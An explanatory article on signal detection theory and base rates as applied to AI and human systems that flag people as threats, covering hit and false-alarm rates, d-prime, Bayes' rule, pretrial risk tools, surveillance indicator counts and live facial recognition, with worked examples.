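# Base rates and decision thresholds for AI systems that flag people as dangerous

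## Hits, misses, false alarms and the threshold between them

Threat-detection systems sort people, or their actions, into possible dangers and everything else. Police forces, courts, schools, airports, employers and technology companies run them, and many now use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. Face matching compares a face on camera with a stored list of wanted or banned people. Weapon detection searches video or scanner images for guns and knives. Threat detection in conversations searches messages, posts or chatbot exchanges for signs that someone means to hurt somebody. Risk scores combine facts from a person's record, such as age and earlier arrests, into a number that represents the chance of later violence. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) reports that over one million US defendants a year go through such an assessment before trial.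 Insider-threat detection looks for employees whose log-ins, downloads or movements depart from the usual pattern. Monitors of AI agents check the actions of AI models that carry out tasks on their own, such as running code, for signs of sabotage or theft.

These systems usually output a yes or a no, whatever their input. A *flag* is an output that marks a person or case as a possible threat. An *alert* is a flag that has reached a person who may act on it, such as a guard or a police officer.

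### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

A yes/no decision about a case that either is or is not a threat can end in four ways.

| | System flags the case | System does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Real threat | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless case | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The *hit rate* is the share of real threats that the system flags. In other fields it is called sensitivity, recall or the true positive rate. The *false-alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that the system flags. These two rates determine the rest of the table, since every threat that isn't flagged is a miss and every harmless case that isn't flagged is a correct rejection.

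The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science works through an invented memory test similar in structure to a watch-list search. A participant studies 25 faces, then sees them mixed with 25 new ones and calls each face old or new. The participant makes 21 hits, 4 misses, 4 false alarms and 21 correct rejections. The hit rate is 21/25, or 84%, and the false-alarm rate is 4/25, or 16%. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the *likelihood ratio*, here 5.25, so an old face is a little over five times as likely as a new one to be called old. *Precision* (also called positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are right. The participant said "old" 25 times and was right 21 times, so precision is 84%. The *base rate* is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that are real threats. In this test it is 50%, because half the faces are old.

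The hit rate is the share of real threats that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged people who are real threats. The two are equal in this example only because it has as many threats as non-threats and as many misses as false alarms. When threats are rare, the hit rate can be high and precision very low.

A hit rate can't show how well a detector works without a false-alarm rate. In a memory test, someone who calls every face "old" gets all 25 old faces right, even if they remember none of them. Likewise, a claim that a camera system catches 98% of guns isn't enough to judge the system until someone has also counted the phones and umbrellas it flags.

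### Signal detection theory

The theory that connects these quantities came from radar, where an operator must distinguish an aircraft's echo from random noise. The Association for Psychological Science's profile *John Swets* credits the psychologist with borrowing the idea from radar experts of the Second World War and adapting it to human decisions. Researchers at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group developed the mathematics in the 1950s, according to Acoustics Today (2021). Their paper *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) describes an observer who receives a varying voltage and must decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied the approach to people looking for faint lights against an evenly lit background.

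In 1860, Gustav Fechner proposed that noise in the nervous system makes the felt heaviness of a weight vary from one lift to the next, so the lighter of two weights sometimes feels heavier. On that view, a person who picks the wrong weight may be accurately reporting what they felt rather than guessing, and the pattern of their errors shows how different the two weights feel to them.

The model reduces all the evidence about a case to a single score. Threats tend to score higher than harmless cases, but some harmless cases score higher than some threats. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), whose examples in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* include violence prediction and luggage searches, illustrate the model with eye pressure readings. In their illustration, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and eyes with glaucoma from 10 to 50. A reading below 10 can come only from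 a healthy eye and a reading above 40 only from an eye with glaucoma, but anything between 10 and 40 can come from either. Plotted as curves, the two groups form overlapping humps.

The *threshold* is the lowest score at which a case gets flagged. If it is 30, the doctor treats every reading of 30 or more as glaucoma. Lowering it to 20 flags more diseased eyes, but also more healthy ones. Any threshold in the range where diseased and healthy readings overlap will misclassify some eyes.

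A high false-alarm rate can have two causes, which call for different remedies. *Targets of discrimination* (Greenwald, Oakes and Hoffman, 2003), a study of mistaken weapon sightings, illustrates this with a radiologist whose biopsies find lung cancer less often in men than in women. Healthy and malignant tissue may be harder to tell apart on the men's X-rays, or the radiologist may be more willing to order a biopsy for a man. Clearer images would help in the first case, and a stricter threshold for men in the second.

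### Measuring the detector and the threshold separately

Signal detection theory gives each of the two causes its own number. *Discriminability*, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the middles of the two humps in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The *criterion*, c, is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between them. Both follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

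d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, take a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5. Hence d′ = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0, and c = −½ (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. The humps lie two standard deviations apart, and the threshold stands half a standard deviation to the lenient side of the midpoint. A positive c would mean a strict threshold, one that takes more evidence to cross. (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the meaning, and others measure c from the middle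 of the harmless hump, so it pays to check before comparing figures.)

Percent correct, the measure most people would use, combines sensitivity with the placement of the threshold. The participant in the memory test got 84% of all the faces right. The encyclopedia compares this participant with a second, who recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old, and so gets only 74% right. Both have a d′ of 2.0, so they are equally good at telling old faces from new. The second scores lower because they say "old" on weaker evidence, with a c of −1 compared with 0 for the first.

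*Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) reprints d′ values from earlier research: 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying a face, 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 2.0 for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, and between 1.5 and 2.7 for polygraphs. Values of 3 or more are rare. With the threshold at the midpoint, where the two error rates are equal, a d′ of 1 means error rates of about 30% and a d′ of 2 about 15%. Getting both down to 1% takes a d′ above 4.5. The reprinted values are mostly old figures for medical tests, forecasts and human witnesses, so they give a sense of scale but don't predict how any particular AI system will perform. Scurich and colleagues had no data from which to estimate d′ for the scores then used to pick out low-risk airline passengers.

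### Moving along a curve, or onto a better one

Keep the detector fixed at d′ = 2 and slide the threshold from lenient to strict. The model then gives these rates:

| c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 98% | 50% | 2.0 |
| −0.5 | 93% | 31% | 3.0 |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 5.3 |
| +0.5 | 69% | 7% | 10.4 |
| +1.0 | 50% | 2% | 22 |

Each step down the table removes false alarms and adds misses. It also makes a flag stronger evidence, because the false-alarm rate falls faster than the hit rate. A flag at the strictest setting is eleven times as strong as evidence as a flag at the most lenient, but the system misses half of the threats at that setting.

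The *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radio engineering) plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It climbs from the bottom left corner, where the system flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. If a detector is no better than chance, its curve is the diagonal between those corners. The better the detector, the further its curve bows towards the top left. At a false-alarm rate of 16%, a detector with a d′ of 1 catches 50% of threats, one with a d′ of 2 catches 84%, and one with a d′ of 3 catches 98%. Changing a detector's threshold can't raise its hit rate while keeping its false-alarm rate the same. The best threshold for a given detector depends on how bad each type of error is and how common threats are.

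The curve also shows whether a change in results reflects a better detector or only a different threshold. Swets and colleagues describe breast-cancer screening at two thresholds. Acting on a 5% probability of cancer finds 80% of cancers, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Acting on a 2% probability finds 95%, with a false-alarm rate of 50%. They leave the reader to judge whether both results lie on the same curve. The formula gives a d′ of 1.68 for the first and 1.64 for the second, so for practical purposes they do. The lower threshold therefore accounts for all 15 of the extra cancers found in every hundred, and it also produces 30 more false alarms per hundred healthy women.

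People who compare detectors often reduce the curve to a single number, the area under it (AUC), which runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Under the model, a d′ of 2 gives an AUC of 0.92. As Pollanen points out, the AUC measures how well a tool ranks people, and a judge cannot read directly from it how often a "high risk" label is correct.

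A flag's likelihood ratio is an average over every case above the threshold, and cases close to the threshold are weaker evidence of a threat than that average. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, flags have a likelihood ratio of 3.0. But at the threshold itself, the distribution of scores for threats is only 0.37 times as high as the distribution for harmless cases, so a score just above the threshold is, on its own, evidence against a threat. This ratio of heights is also the slope of the ROC curve at that point. A system that reports only the flag, without the score, leaves out the information needed to tell weak cases from strong ones.

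Some operators deliberately make selection partly random. Scurich and colleagues, who had expected a fixed cut-off, learned from the Transportation Security Administration that a better score only raised a passenger's probability of being chosen for quicker airport screening, so that an attacker could not count on a pattern.

### Where the bell curves fail

The d′ calculations so far assume that both humps are normal curves with the same spread. If either assumption fails, d′ changes when the threshold moves, even though the detector is the same. Checking these assumptions requires hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds, or graded ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. When both axes of the ROC plot are converted to z values, two normal curves give a straight line, whose slope is one only if their spreads are equal. This check is easy for software that outputs a score, because an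 analyst can try every threshold on the same test cases, but it is harder for a guard who says only "gun" or "no gun".

A single threshold may not be the best rule when signal and noise scores have unequal spreads. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* shows a case in which the signal scores spread three times as widely as the noise scores. The two curves then cross twice, so very low scores as well as very high ones point to a signal, and the best rule would flag both.

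A detector that catches all 25 of 25 test threats has a hit rate of 1, which makes d′ infinite because z(1) is infinite. A common fix is to count the result as 24.5 out of 25, or 0.98. With a false-alarm rate of 16%, this gives a d′ of 3.0. If the detector had caught 250 out of 250, the same fix would give 3.9. The larger test does justify more confidence, but part of any d′ calculated this way comes from the size of the test, and tests with many real threats are hard to obtain. The area under a curve drawn directly from the scores avoids the bell-curve assumption, but it is no less uncertain when the test includes few threats.

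### From a score to a probability

Many systems attach a probability to a case. *Calibration* is how closely these probabilities, or a person's stated confidence, match how often the judgement proves right. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, gives the example that a predicted risk of 10% is well calibrated if about 10% of patients given that prediction die. Calibration is independent of discriminability, so a model can rank every patient correctly and still state risks that are all double what they should be.

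Rescaling the scores until they match observed frequencies fixes bad calibration, but Pollanen proves that it doesn't change how well the system detects dangerous people. If the rescaling keeps people in the same order, every old threshold has a new counterpart that flags exactly the same people, so the hits, false alarms, likelihood ratio and ROC curve all stay the same.

To get from a flag to the probability of a threat, the reasoning has to turn round. A hit rate gives the chance of a flag when there is a threat, and the person holding an alert needs the chance of a threat when there is a flag. Bayes' rule makes the turn, and is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The rule then reads:

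odds of a threat after a flag = odds of a threat before the flag × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Dividing the resulting odds by one plus those odds converts them to a probability, which is the precision. The rule holds for any yes/no judgement, whether by a neural network or a police officer, and does not assume bell-curve distributions.

The likelihood ratio depends on the detector and its threshold, while the odds before the flag depend on the base rate among the people screened. A calibrated probability already includes a base rate, so a score that is well calibrated for defendants awaiting trial will give probabilities that are too high in a population where violence is much rarer, even if it ranks people just as well.

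## Define the danger and estimate how common it is

To estimate the odds that a case is a threat before any flag, we must count the real threats among the screened cases, and to do that we must first define a threat. Detection systems use four different definitions.

| Target | A flag is correct if | When someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Person on a watchlist | The face belongs to a listed person | At once, from an identity document |
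| Visible weapon | The object is a real gun or knife | Within minutes, by looking closer |
| Stated intention | The words express a wish or plan to hurt someone | On reading, though readers may disagree |
| Future violent act | The person commits the act within a set period | When the period ends, if nobody has intervened |

A correct face match shows who someone is. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where police software scanned about 170,000 fans and produced 2,470 flags, 2,297 of them wrong. The other 173 correctly matched people on the police list, but they don't show that any of those people had come to hurt someone. Police could also raise the base rate of listed people in a stadium by adding names to the list, without the crowd becoming any more dangerous.

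A weapon flag is correct if the object is a weapon that the definition covers. An off-duty officer's pistol counts as a hit unless the definition excludes lawful carriers, and a gun inside a bag isn't a miss if the system is meant to detect only visible weapons. If the system is meant to detect stated intentions, flagging a sincere threat is correct even if the writer never carries it out. The same flag is a false alarm if the system is meant to predict violence, and an attacker who wrote nothing then counts as a miss.

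When a system flags someone for a future act, there is not yet a fact to check the flag against. *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (Buchanan, 2008) raises the possibility that violence is partly random even for a given individual, so that different patients would offend if the same months ran again. That randomness would limit how accurate any predictor could be. Acting on the flag can also make it impossible to check later. If a hospital keeps a patient in and nothing happens, nobody learns whether the patient would have been violent outside. Buchanan wants researchers to test each tool against the outcome that matters for the decision it informs. For a tool used in commitment hearings, that outcome is violence of a kind, and soon enough after discharge, that would have justified keeping the patient in hospital.

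A system's flags can be accurate for one target and mostly wrong for another. Suppose 90% of a camera's gun flags show a real gun, and one in 500 people visibly carrying a gun there means to shoot someone. Only about one flag in 560 then shows an attacker, although the vendor can truthfully advertise 90% precision for guns.

### What goes into the count

The base rate of violent re-arrest before trial depends heavily on the definition used. Pollanen puts the rate of arrest for a violent felony during pretrial release at 2–5% in most US jurisdictions, and often below 2% in New York City. The rate is 20–30% if any new arrest counts. In data from Broward County, Florida, the rate is 17.3% under a broader definition of violence.

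The measured rate also depends on the time window. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, examined 10,871 felony cases from two New Mexico court districts and found a violent outcome in 6%. Released defendants were in the community for 114 days on average, while Pollanen's figures cover release periods of typically 6 to 24 months. The New Mexico rate isn't comparable with the 2–5% because the periods differ and because it covers only people charged with felonies. When people are at risk for very different lengths of time, events per person-year are a safer measure than a plain percentage, though they also mislead if most of the violence comes in the first few weeks.

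Even the denominator can be uncertain. Severson and colleagues say their sample includes only released defendants, but their table of case characteristics lists only 9,067 of the 10,871 as released before trial. If only those 9,067 could have offended in the community, the 651 violent outcomes give a rate of 7.2%.

These are all rates of recorded events. Many American courts use a scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021), from a US project on pretrial policy, defines the tool's violent outcome as a new arrest on a violent charge. Some arrests are mistaken, and much violence never leads to an arrest, so the recorded rate may be above or below the rate of actual offences. The recorded rate also depends partly on where police look.

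The population screened is often larger than the population with known outcomes. A judge uses a risk score on everyone who comes before the court, but researchers see what happens only to the people who go free. APPR reports that 36% of the people booked into jail in Pierce County, Washington, in 2017 and 2018 stayed there, and that those with higher scores were more likely to stay. Suppose 3% of the released people in such a county are re-arrested for violence. The base rate for everyone booked is then 3% if the detained people would have had the same rate, 4.1% if they would have had twice that rate, and 7.3% if they would have had five times that rate. Pollanen argues that the missing outcomes make only a modest difference, citing a study in which releasing borderline detainees raised violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. But that result provides little evidence about the people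 whom judges were surest about detaining.

The number of people a tool flags can't replace a definition of the danger or an estimate of how common it is. The PSA flagged 26% of assessed defendants in Grant County, New Mexico, for possible violence, and 8% in Los Alamos County. Those percentages are the shares of defendants who had certain risk factors. In the sample with known outcomes, the tool flagged 13%, about twice the share who had a violent outcome.

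For software that reads messages or watches video, the base rate depends on the unit counted. If a platform has 100,000 accounts that send 10 million messages a month, and 20 of those accounts each send five threatening messages, the base rate is 1 in 5,000 accounts but 1 in 100,000 messages. The false-alarm rate must use the same unit. If the software wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and its errors are independent, a harmless account that sends 100 messages has a 9.5% chance of being flagged at least once. The same problem arises with camera-hours and single video frames, or with an AI agent's whole task and its individual commands.

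### Estimating a rate from few events, or none

The *reference class* is the group of past cases used to calculate the rate. A narrow class resembles the case at hand more closely, but it contains fewer events. In the New Mexico data, for example, the violent outcome rate across five courts ranged from 3.8% in Belen to 6.7% in Cuba. Cuba is a small town, and its court contributed only 373 cases, about 25 of them with a violent outcome.

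An interval shows how much such a figure could owe to chance. For a share p of n cases, a standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For Cuba this gives an interval of 4.6% to 9.7%, and for Belen, with 584 cases, 2.5% to 5.6%. The intervals overlap, so the two courts may differ much less than their headline rates suggest. The largest court, with 5,565 cases and a rate of 6.0%, has an interval of 5.4% to 6.7%. These intervals don't account for bad records. Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 cases and dropped about four-fifths of them, largely because outcomes were incomplete or jail data were unreliable. Some jails had supplied handwritten or badly scanned release logs.

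When no events have been observed, the true rate may still be above zero. If each of n independent cases has a probability p of being a threat, the chance of seeing no threats is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. For example, a school district with 10,000 pupils and no attack in ten years has 100,000 pupil-years of experience. That rules out a rate above 3 per 100,000 pupil-years with 95% confidence, but any lower rate remains possible. If there had been one attack in that period, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000 pupil-years, with the upper end more than 200 times the lower.

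The usual remedy is a wider reference class. Suppose, using invented figures, that comparable districts had 4 attacks in 20 million pupil-years. The estimated rate is then 1 attack per 5 million pupil-years, with a 95% range from about 1 in 18 million to 1 in 2 million. At that rate we would expect 0.02 attacks in the single district in ten years, so its clean record is hardly evidence that it is safer than the others. Pooling assumes that the districts are alike in the ways that affect the risk, and an analyst who doubts this should widen the range further.

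A rate of 1 in 5 million is 150,000 times lower than a pretrial rate of 3%. Mass attacks and terrorist plots are at the rare end of this range. Scientific American calls the base rate of terrorists in the population "microscopic" and adds that plots don't always have clear warning signs, which also makes the detector weak. Experience with pretrial tools, whose users see dozens of violent outcomes in every thousand cases, is therefore a poor guide to a system that looks for future mass attackers.

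Later calculations should use the whole range of estimates, because under Bayes' rule any error in the starting odds changes the odds after a flag by the same factor. A pretrial rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and 5% means 1 to 19, so the odds after a flag differ by a factor of 2.6. In the school example the factor is about nine. If a threshold looks sensible at one end of the range and indefensible at the other, the data are not enough to decide where to set it.

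### When a test is worse than no test

A test that separates two groups better than chance can still cause more mistakes than having no test. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test must produce more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone would. They complained that most published tests were hard to judge by that standard because reports "virtually never" gave the base rates.

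If a detector with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% screens 1,000 people, of whom 300 are dangerous, it misses 48 dangerous people and wrongly flags 112 harmless ones, for 160 errors. Declaring everyone harmless would produce 300 errors, so the detector helps. If only 100 of the 1,000 are dangerous, the same detector misses 16 and wrongly flags 144, which is again 160 errors. Declaring everyone harmless would then produce only 100 errors, so using the detector is worse.

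The general condition is that flagging beats declaring everyone harmless only when

base rate × hit rate > (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

or, put differently, when more than half of the flags are right. This detector needs a base rate above 16%. By the same reasoning, once the base rate passes 84%, declaring everyone dangerous makes fewer errors than the detector does. *Predictive validities* (2009) makes a similar point about university admissions. When 60% of applicants are qualified, a test whose scores correlate at only 0.15 with later success, roughly the figure it gives for the GRE, does worse on total errors than admissions made without it.

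Counting errors this way treats a missed attack and a needless bag search as equally bad, which few people would accept. For very rare dangers, it nearly always favours flagging nobody. The argument shows that a detector's success in a high-risk group is no evidence that it will be useful in a low-risk one. It doesn't prove that screening for rare threats is pointless, and a stricter threshold could make the detector in the example useful.

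The detector's accuracy may also change between populations. Buchanan notes that the same instruments are more accurate in some groups than in others because risk factors carry different weights in each. Severson and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.57, barely above chance, for the PSA's violence flag in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, while Pollanen cites 0.64–0.66 from a statewide validation elsewhere. Bokhari (2023) reviewed clinical judgement and statistical tools in *Clinical (In)Efficiency in the Prediction of Dangerous Behavior* and concluded that neither is nearly accurate enough to justify routine use.

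### Raising the base rate by selecting first

Doctors usually test for rare diseases in patients with symptoms rather than in people chosen at random. Scientific American explains that the disease is far more common among these patients. A threat-detection programme can likewise examine only people about whom someone has already raised a concern.

Suppose a city of a million people contains 100 real threats, and a tip line receives reports on 40 of them and on 2,000 harmless people. The base rate rises from 1 in 10,000 in the city to about 2% among the people reported. But the other 60 threats never reach the detector. If it catches 84% of the 40 reported threats, the programme catches only 34% of the city's threats, so quoting the 84% alone overstates the programme's effectiveness.

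Selection can also weaken the detector. Buchanan describes Gordon's partialing error, in which a predictor loses accuracy in a group whose members are already alike on the traits it relies on. If every patient in a secure hospital has a criminal record, having a record no longer helps distinguish the dangerous patients from the rest. A second-stage detector therefore needs evidence that the first stage didn't use. Multiplying the odds by the same evidence twice makes the estimate more confident than the evidence justifies.

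### Do past rates still apply?

Past rates can mislead because attackers adapt and circumstances change. A rate from five years ago may predate a current weapon, grievance or technology, and a rate may be low because screening deters people. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) describes statistical prediction as turning past rates into uncertainty about the future. It also notes that Meehl's finding that statistical rules beat expert intuition applies to problems with a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Predicting a new kind of attack may meet neither condition.

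Part of this objection concerns the detector, not the base rate. When attackers learn to hide their guns or avoid certain words, the hit rate falls, but the number of attackers doesn't rise. Where the danger itself has grown, the remedy is to give recent data more weight, repeat the estimate on a schedule and widen the range. Severson and colleagues recommend regular revalidation, and an earlier study in Bernalillo County found that defendants' failure rates changed over time. Specific intelligence about a planned attack is a good reason to raise the odds for the people or places it concerns, but raising them for everyone else needs separate evidence.

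Even a large rise in the base rate may leave most flags wrong. Pollanen doubled the pretrial rate from 3% to 6% and found that current tools were still far from accurate enough for most violence flags to be correct. If mass attackers became ten times as common as in the school example, the rate would still be only 1 in 500,000 a year. Anyone who sets past rates aside still assumes a rate, because treating a flag as probably right implies one. For a danger with no close precedent, plausible rates may span several orders of magnitude, and the choice of threshold then depends more on judgement about the harm from false alarms and missed dangers than on a count of past events.

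## Calculate what share of flags will be right

The base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together determine precision. Suppose a city uses a system with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate to screen 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are real threats.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless people | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

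Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are right, so precision is just under 1%. It is this low even though the system classifies 99% of the city correctly, because harmless people outnumber threats by almost 10,000 to one. A flag still raises the chance that someone is a threat from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 102.

A better hit rate would hardly help, because a system that missed nobody would add only one true flag to the 99. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,000 false flags and a precision of 9%, and cutting it to 0.01% would leave about 100 false flags and a precision of 50%. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate.

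Computer security has the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them produced by break-ins. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless records produces ten false flags a day, so about 66% of its flags are right. If it catches only 70% of the break-in records, that share falls to 58%. The paper concludes that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's performance more than failures to recognise attacks do.

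### The likelihood ratio a flag needs

The same reasoning can run backwards, from the precision someone wants to the detector they would need. Let π be the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. In these symbols, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a flag is right:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × (h ÷ f)

For precision to be at least α, these odds must be at least α ÷ (1 − α). Solving for the likelihood ratio h ÷ f gives the bound that Pollanen calls the Likelihood Ratio Wall:

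h ÷ f ≥ [α ÷ (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) ÷ π]

The table lists the likelihood ratios it requires. Pollanen calculated all the columns except the last, which applies the formula to the city above.

| Precision wanted | Base rate 10% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.0 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 33 | 3,333 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 19 | 32.3 | 49 | 99 | 9,999 |
| 75% | 27 | 57 | 97 | 147 | 297 | 29,997 |
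| 90% | 81 | 171 | 291 | 441 | 891 | 89,991 |

At the school-attack rate of 1 in 5 million, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 5 million for half the flags to be right.

Pollanen acknowledges that epidemiologists have long used this formula. "Wall" is a strong word for it, since the formula does not limit how good a detector can be. Finding out whether a given tool falls short requires measuring its performance.

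Pollanen uses 50% as a reference point because it matches the "more likely than not" standard of American civil law, but does not propose it as a rule for detention. US federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" of dangerousness before a court detains someone on that ground. In a survey Pollanen cites, federal judges put that standard at about 75% on average. Reaching 75% from a base rate of 3% would require a likelihood ratio of 97.

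### How far pretrial risk tools fall short

Pollanen estimates that existing pretrial tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. The most direct evidence comes from COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in public records of 4,743 people from Broward County, Florida. Its "high risk" flag for violence had a hit rate of 39.6% and a false-alarm rate of 9.2%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3 (95% interval 3.1 to 5.8). At Broward's base rate of 17.3%, precision was 47%. If the likelihood ratio stayed the same, precision would be 18% at a base rate of 5%, 12% at 3% and 8% at 2%. The ratio might differ, because Broward's definition of violence is broader than the violent felonies counted in the lower base rates, and a tool may detect one better than the other.

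For other tools, the range rests mainly on published AUCs, such as a median of 0.68 across 19 instruments. An AUC doesn't fix the likelihood ratio, which rises as the threshold gets stricter. A stricter threshold would therefore make a larger share of flags right, but it would also catch fewer violent defendants. At a 3% base rate, 50% precision requires a likelihood ratio of 32. Under the bell-curve model, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 (a d′ of 0.74) would reach that ratio only at a threshold so strict that it caught roughly one violent defendant in 50,000. A tool with only a few score levels can't be set to a threshold that strict.

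One objection is that the base rate leaves out detained defendants, whose outcomes are unknown. Pollanen replies that if these defendants are far more dangerous than those released, judges are already identifying them without the tool, and if they aren't, the tool is inaccurate for the reasons above. The first part of this reply is weak where judges already see the scores, because the tool may have helped them choose whom to detain. Some of its correct flags would then be missing from the data, since nobody observes what detained people would have done if released.

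Pollanen divides 1 by precision to get the *number needed to detain*, which is how many flagged defendants a court must hold to prevent one violent offence. With a likelihood ratio of 4, the number is 6 at a base rate of 5%, 9 at 3%, 13 at 2% and 25 at 1%. So at 3%, eight of every nine people held would not have committed the offence. The calculation assumes that detention prevents the predicted offence and causes no others, in jail or after release.

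The measure is modelled on the number of patients a doctor must treat for one to benefit, which Pollanen puts at 3 to 100 for effective treatments. A detention figure of 9 falls within that range, but jail burdens a defendant far more than most treatments burden a patient, so the figure is of little use until someone has judged how bad each wrongful detention is.

### Why rescaling the scores cannot help

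Recalibration can't raise precision. Pollanen proves that if rescaled scores keep people in the same order, the system flags the same people at the matching threshold, so the likelihood ratio stays the same. The base rate doesn't change either, so the same share of flags is right.

Some recalibration methods give several neighbouring scores the same new value, which can remove possible thresholds but can't add a better one. Recalibration may still be worth doing. If a report gives a defendant a 40% chance of violence when the true figure for such defendants is 12%, correcting the number could change a judge's decision, though it wouldn't help the tool distinguish that defendant from others with the same score.

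More precision requires new evidence, which is the statistical reason to review flags before acting on them. If the first flag has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a second source has a ratio of 8, the combined ratio is 32, provided their errors are independent.

### Flags built from many small coincidences

Some systems count how many suspicious indicators a person matches, such as places visited, purchases and contacts, and flag anyone with enough matches. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows that these systems can still flag innocent people even when they require many matches. In its central example, a system checks 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator.

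The chance of matching 15 particular indicators chosen in advance is 0.005¹⁵, or about 3 in 10³⁵. But the system accepts any 15, and there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 indicators from 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average, since 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. The number of matches then follows, to a close approximation, a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events:

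P(j matches) = e⁻⁵ × 5ʲ ÷ j!

Adding up the probabilities for 15 matches or more gives 0.0226%, or about 226 false flags per million innocent people.

The number of false flags depends heavily on how many indicators the system uses. If the system grows to 2,000 indicators and keeps its threshold at 15, an innocent person matches ten on average, and the same formula gives over 80,000 false flags per million. An agency could therefore ruin a working system by connecting it to another database. With the original 1,000 indicators, raising the threshold from 15 to 20 would bring the expected number of false flags per million below one. Pollanen argues that beyond a critical scale no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure, but the central example is below that scale. The stricter threshold would miss more real threats, but this model can't be used to estimate how many more because it describes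 only innocent people.

Pollanen counts a system as unreliable once it is almost certain to flag at least one innocent person, which is a much harsher standard than low precision. If this system caught 99 of the 100 real threats in the city of a million, 99 of its 325 flags would be right, a precision of 30%. Its likelihood ratio would be about 4,400, far above that of any pretrial tool.

One of the model's two independence assumptions is that a person's matches are independent of one another. Real matches often aren't. Someone who lives beside a flagged address will match it day after day, and will also match the shops and bus stops around it. Suppose the 1,000 indicators formed 200 groups of five, and all five in a group always matched together. The average would still be five matches, but three matching groups would be enough for a flag, and about 80,000 innocent people per million would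 get one. Unequal match probabilities matter less because, as long as each is small, the result depends almost entirely on their sum.

The other assumption is that different people's matches are independent. A festival or a transport strike may push thousands of people into the same unusual pattern at once. If each person's own chance of a false flag stays the same, the expected total remains 226 per million, but the flags arrive in bursts. This positive dependence leaves more periods with no false flags, so it makes at least one false flag in a given period less likely, whereas Pollanen writes that it makes one more likely.

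### Live facial recognition, where rare targets still give high precision

Some detectors can work well even when the base rate is low. Live facial recognition, which matches people's faces as they walk past, can have a very high likelihood ratio because faces differ from one another in far more ways than criminal records do.

London's Metropolitan Police is the heaviest user of live facial recognition in Britain. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) summarises its latest annual report, which covers September 2024 to September 2025. In that period, cameras scanned more than three million faces, the system falsely flagged ten people, and police made 962 arrests. Officers didn't stop four of the ten, and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, adds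 that the 203 deployments produced 2,077 alerts. If the other 2,067 were correct, precision was 99.5%.

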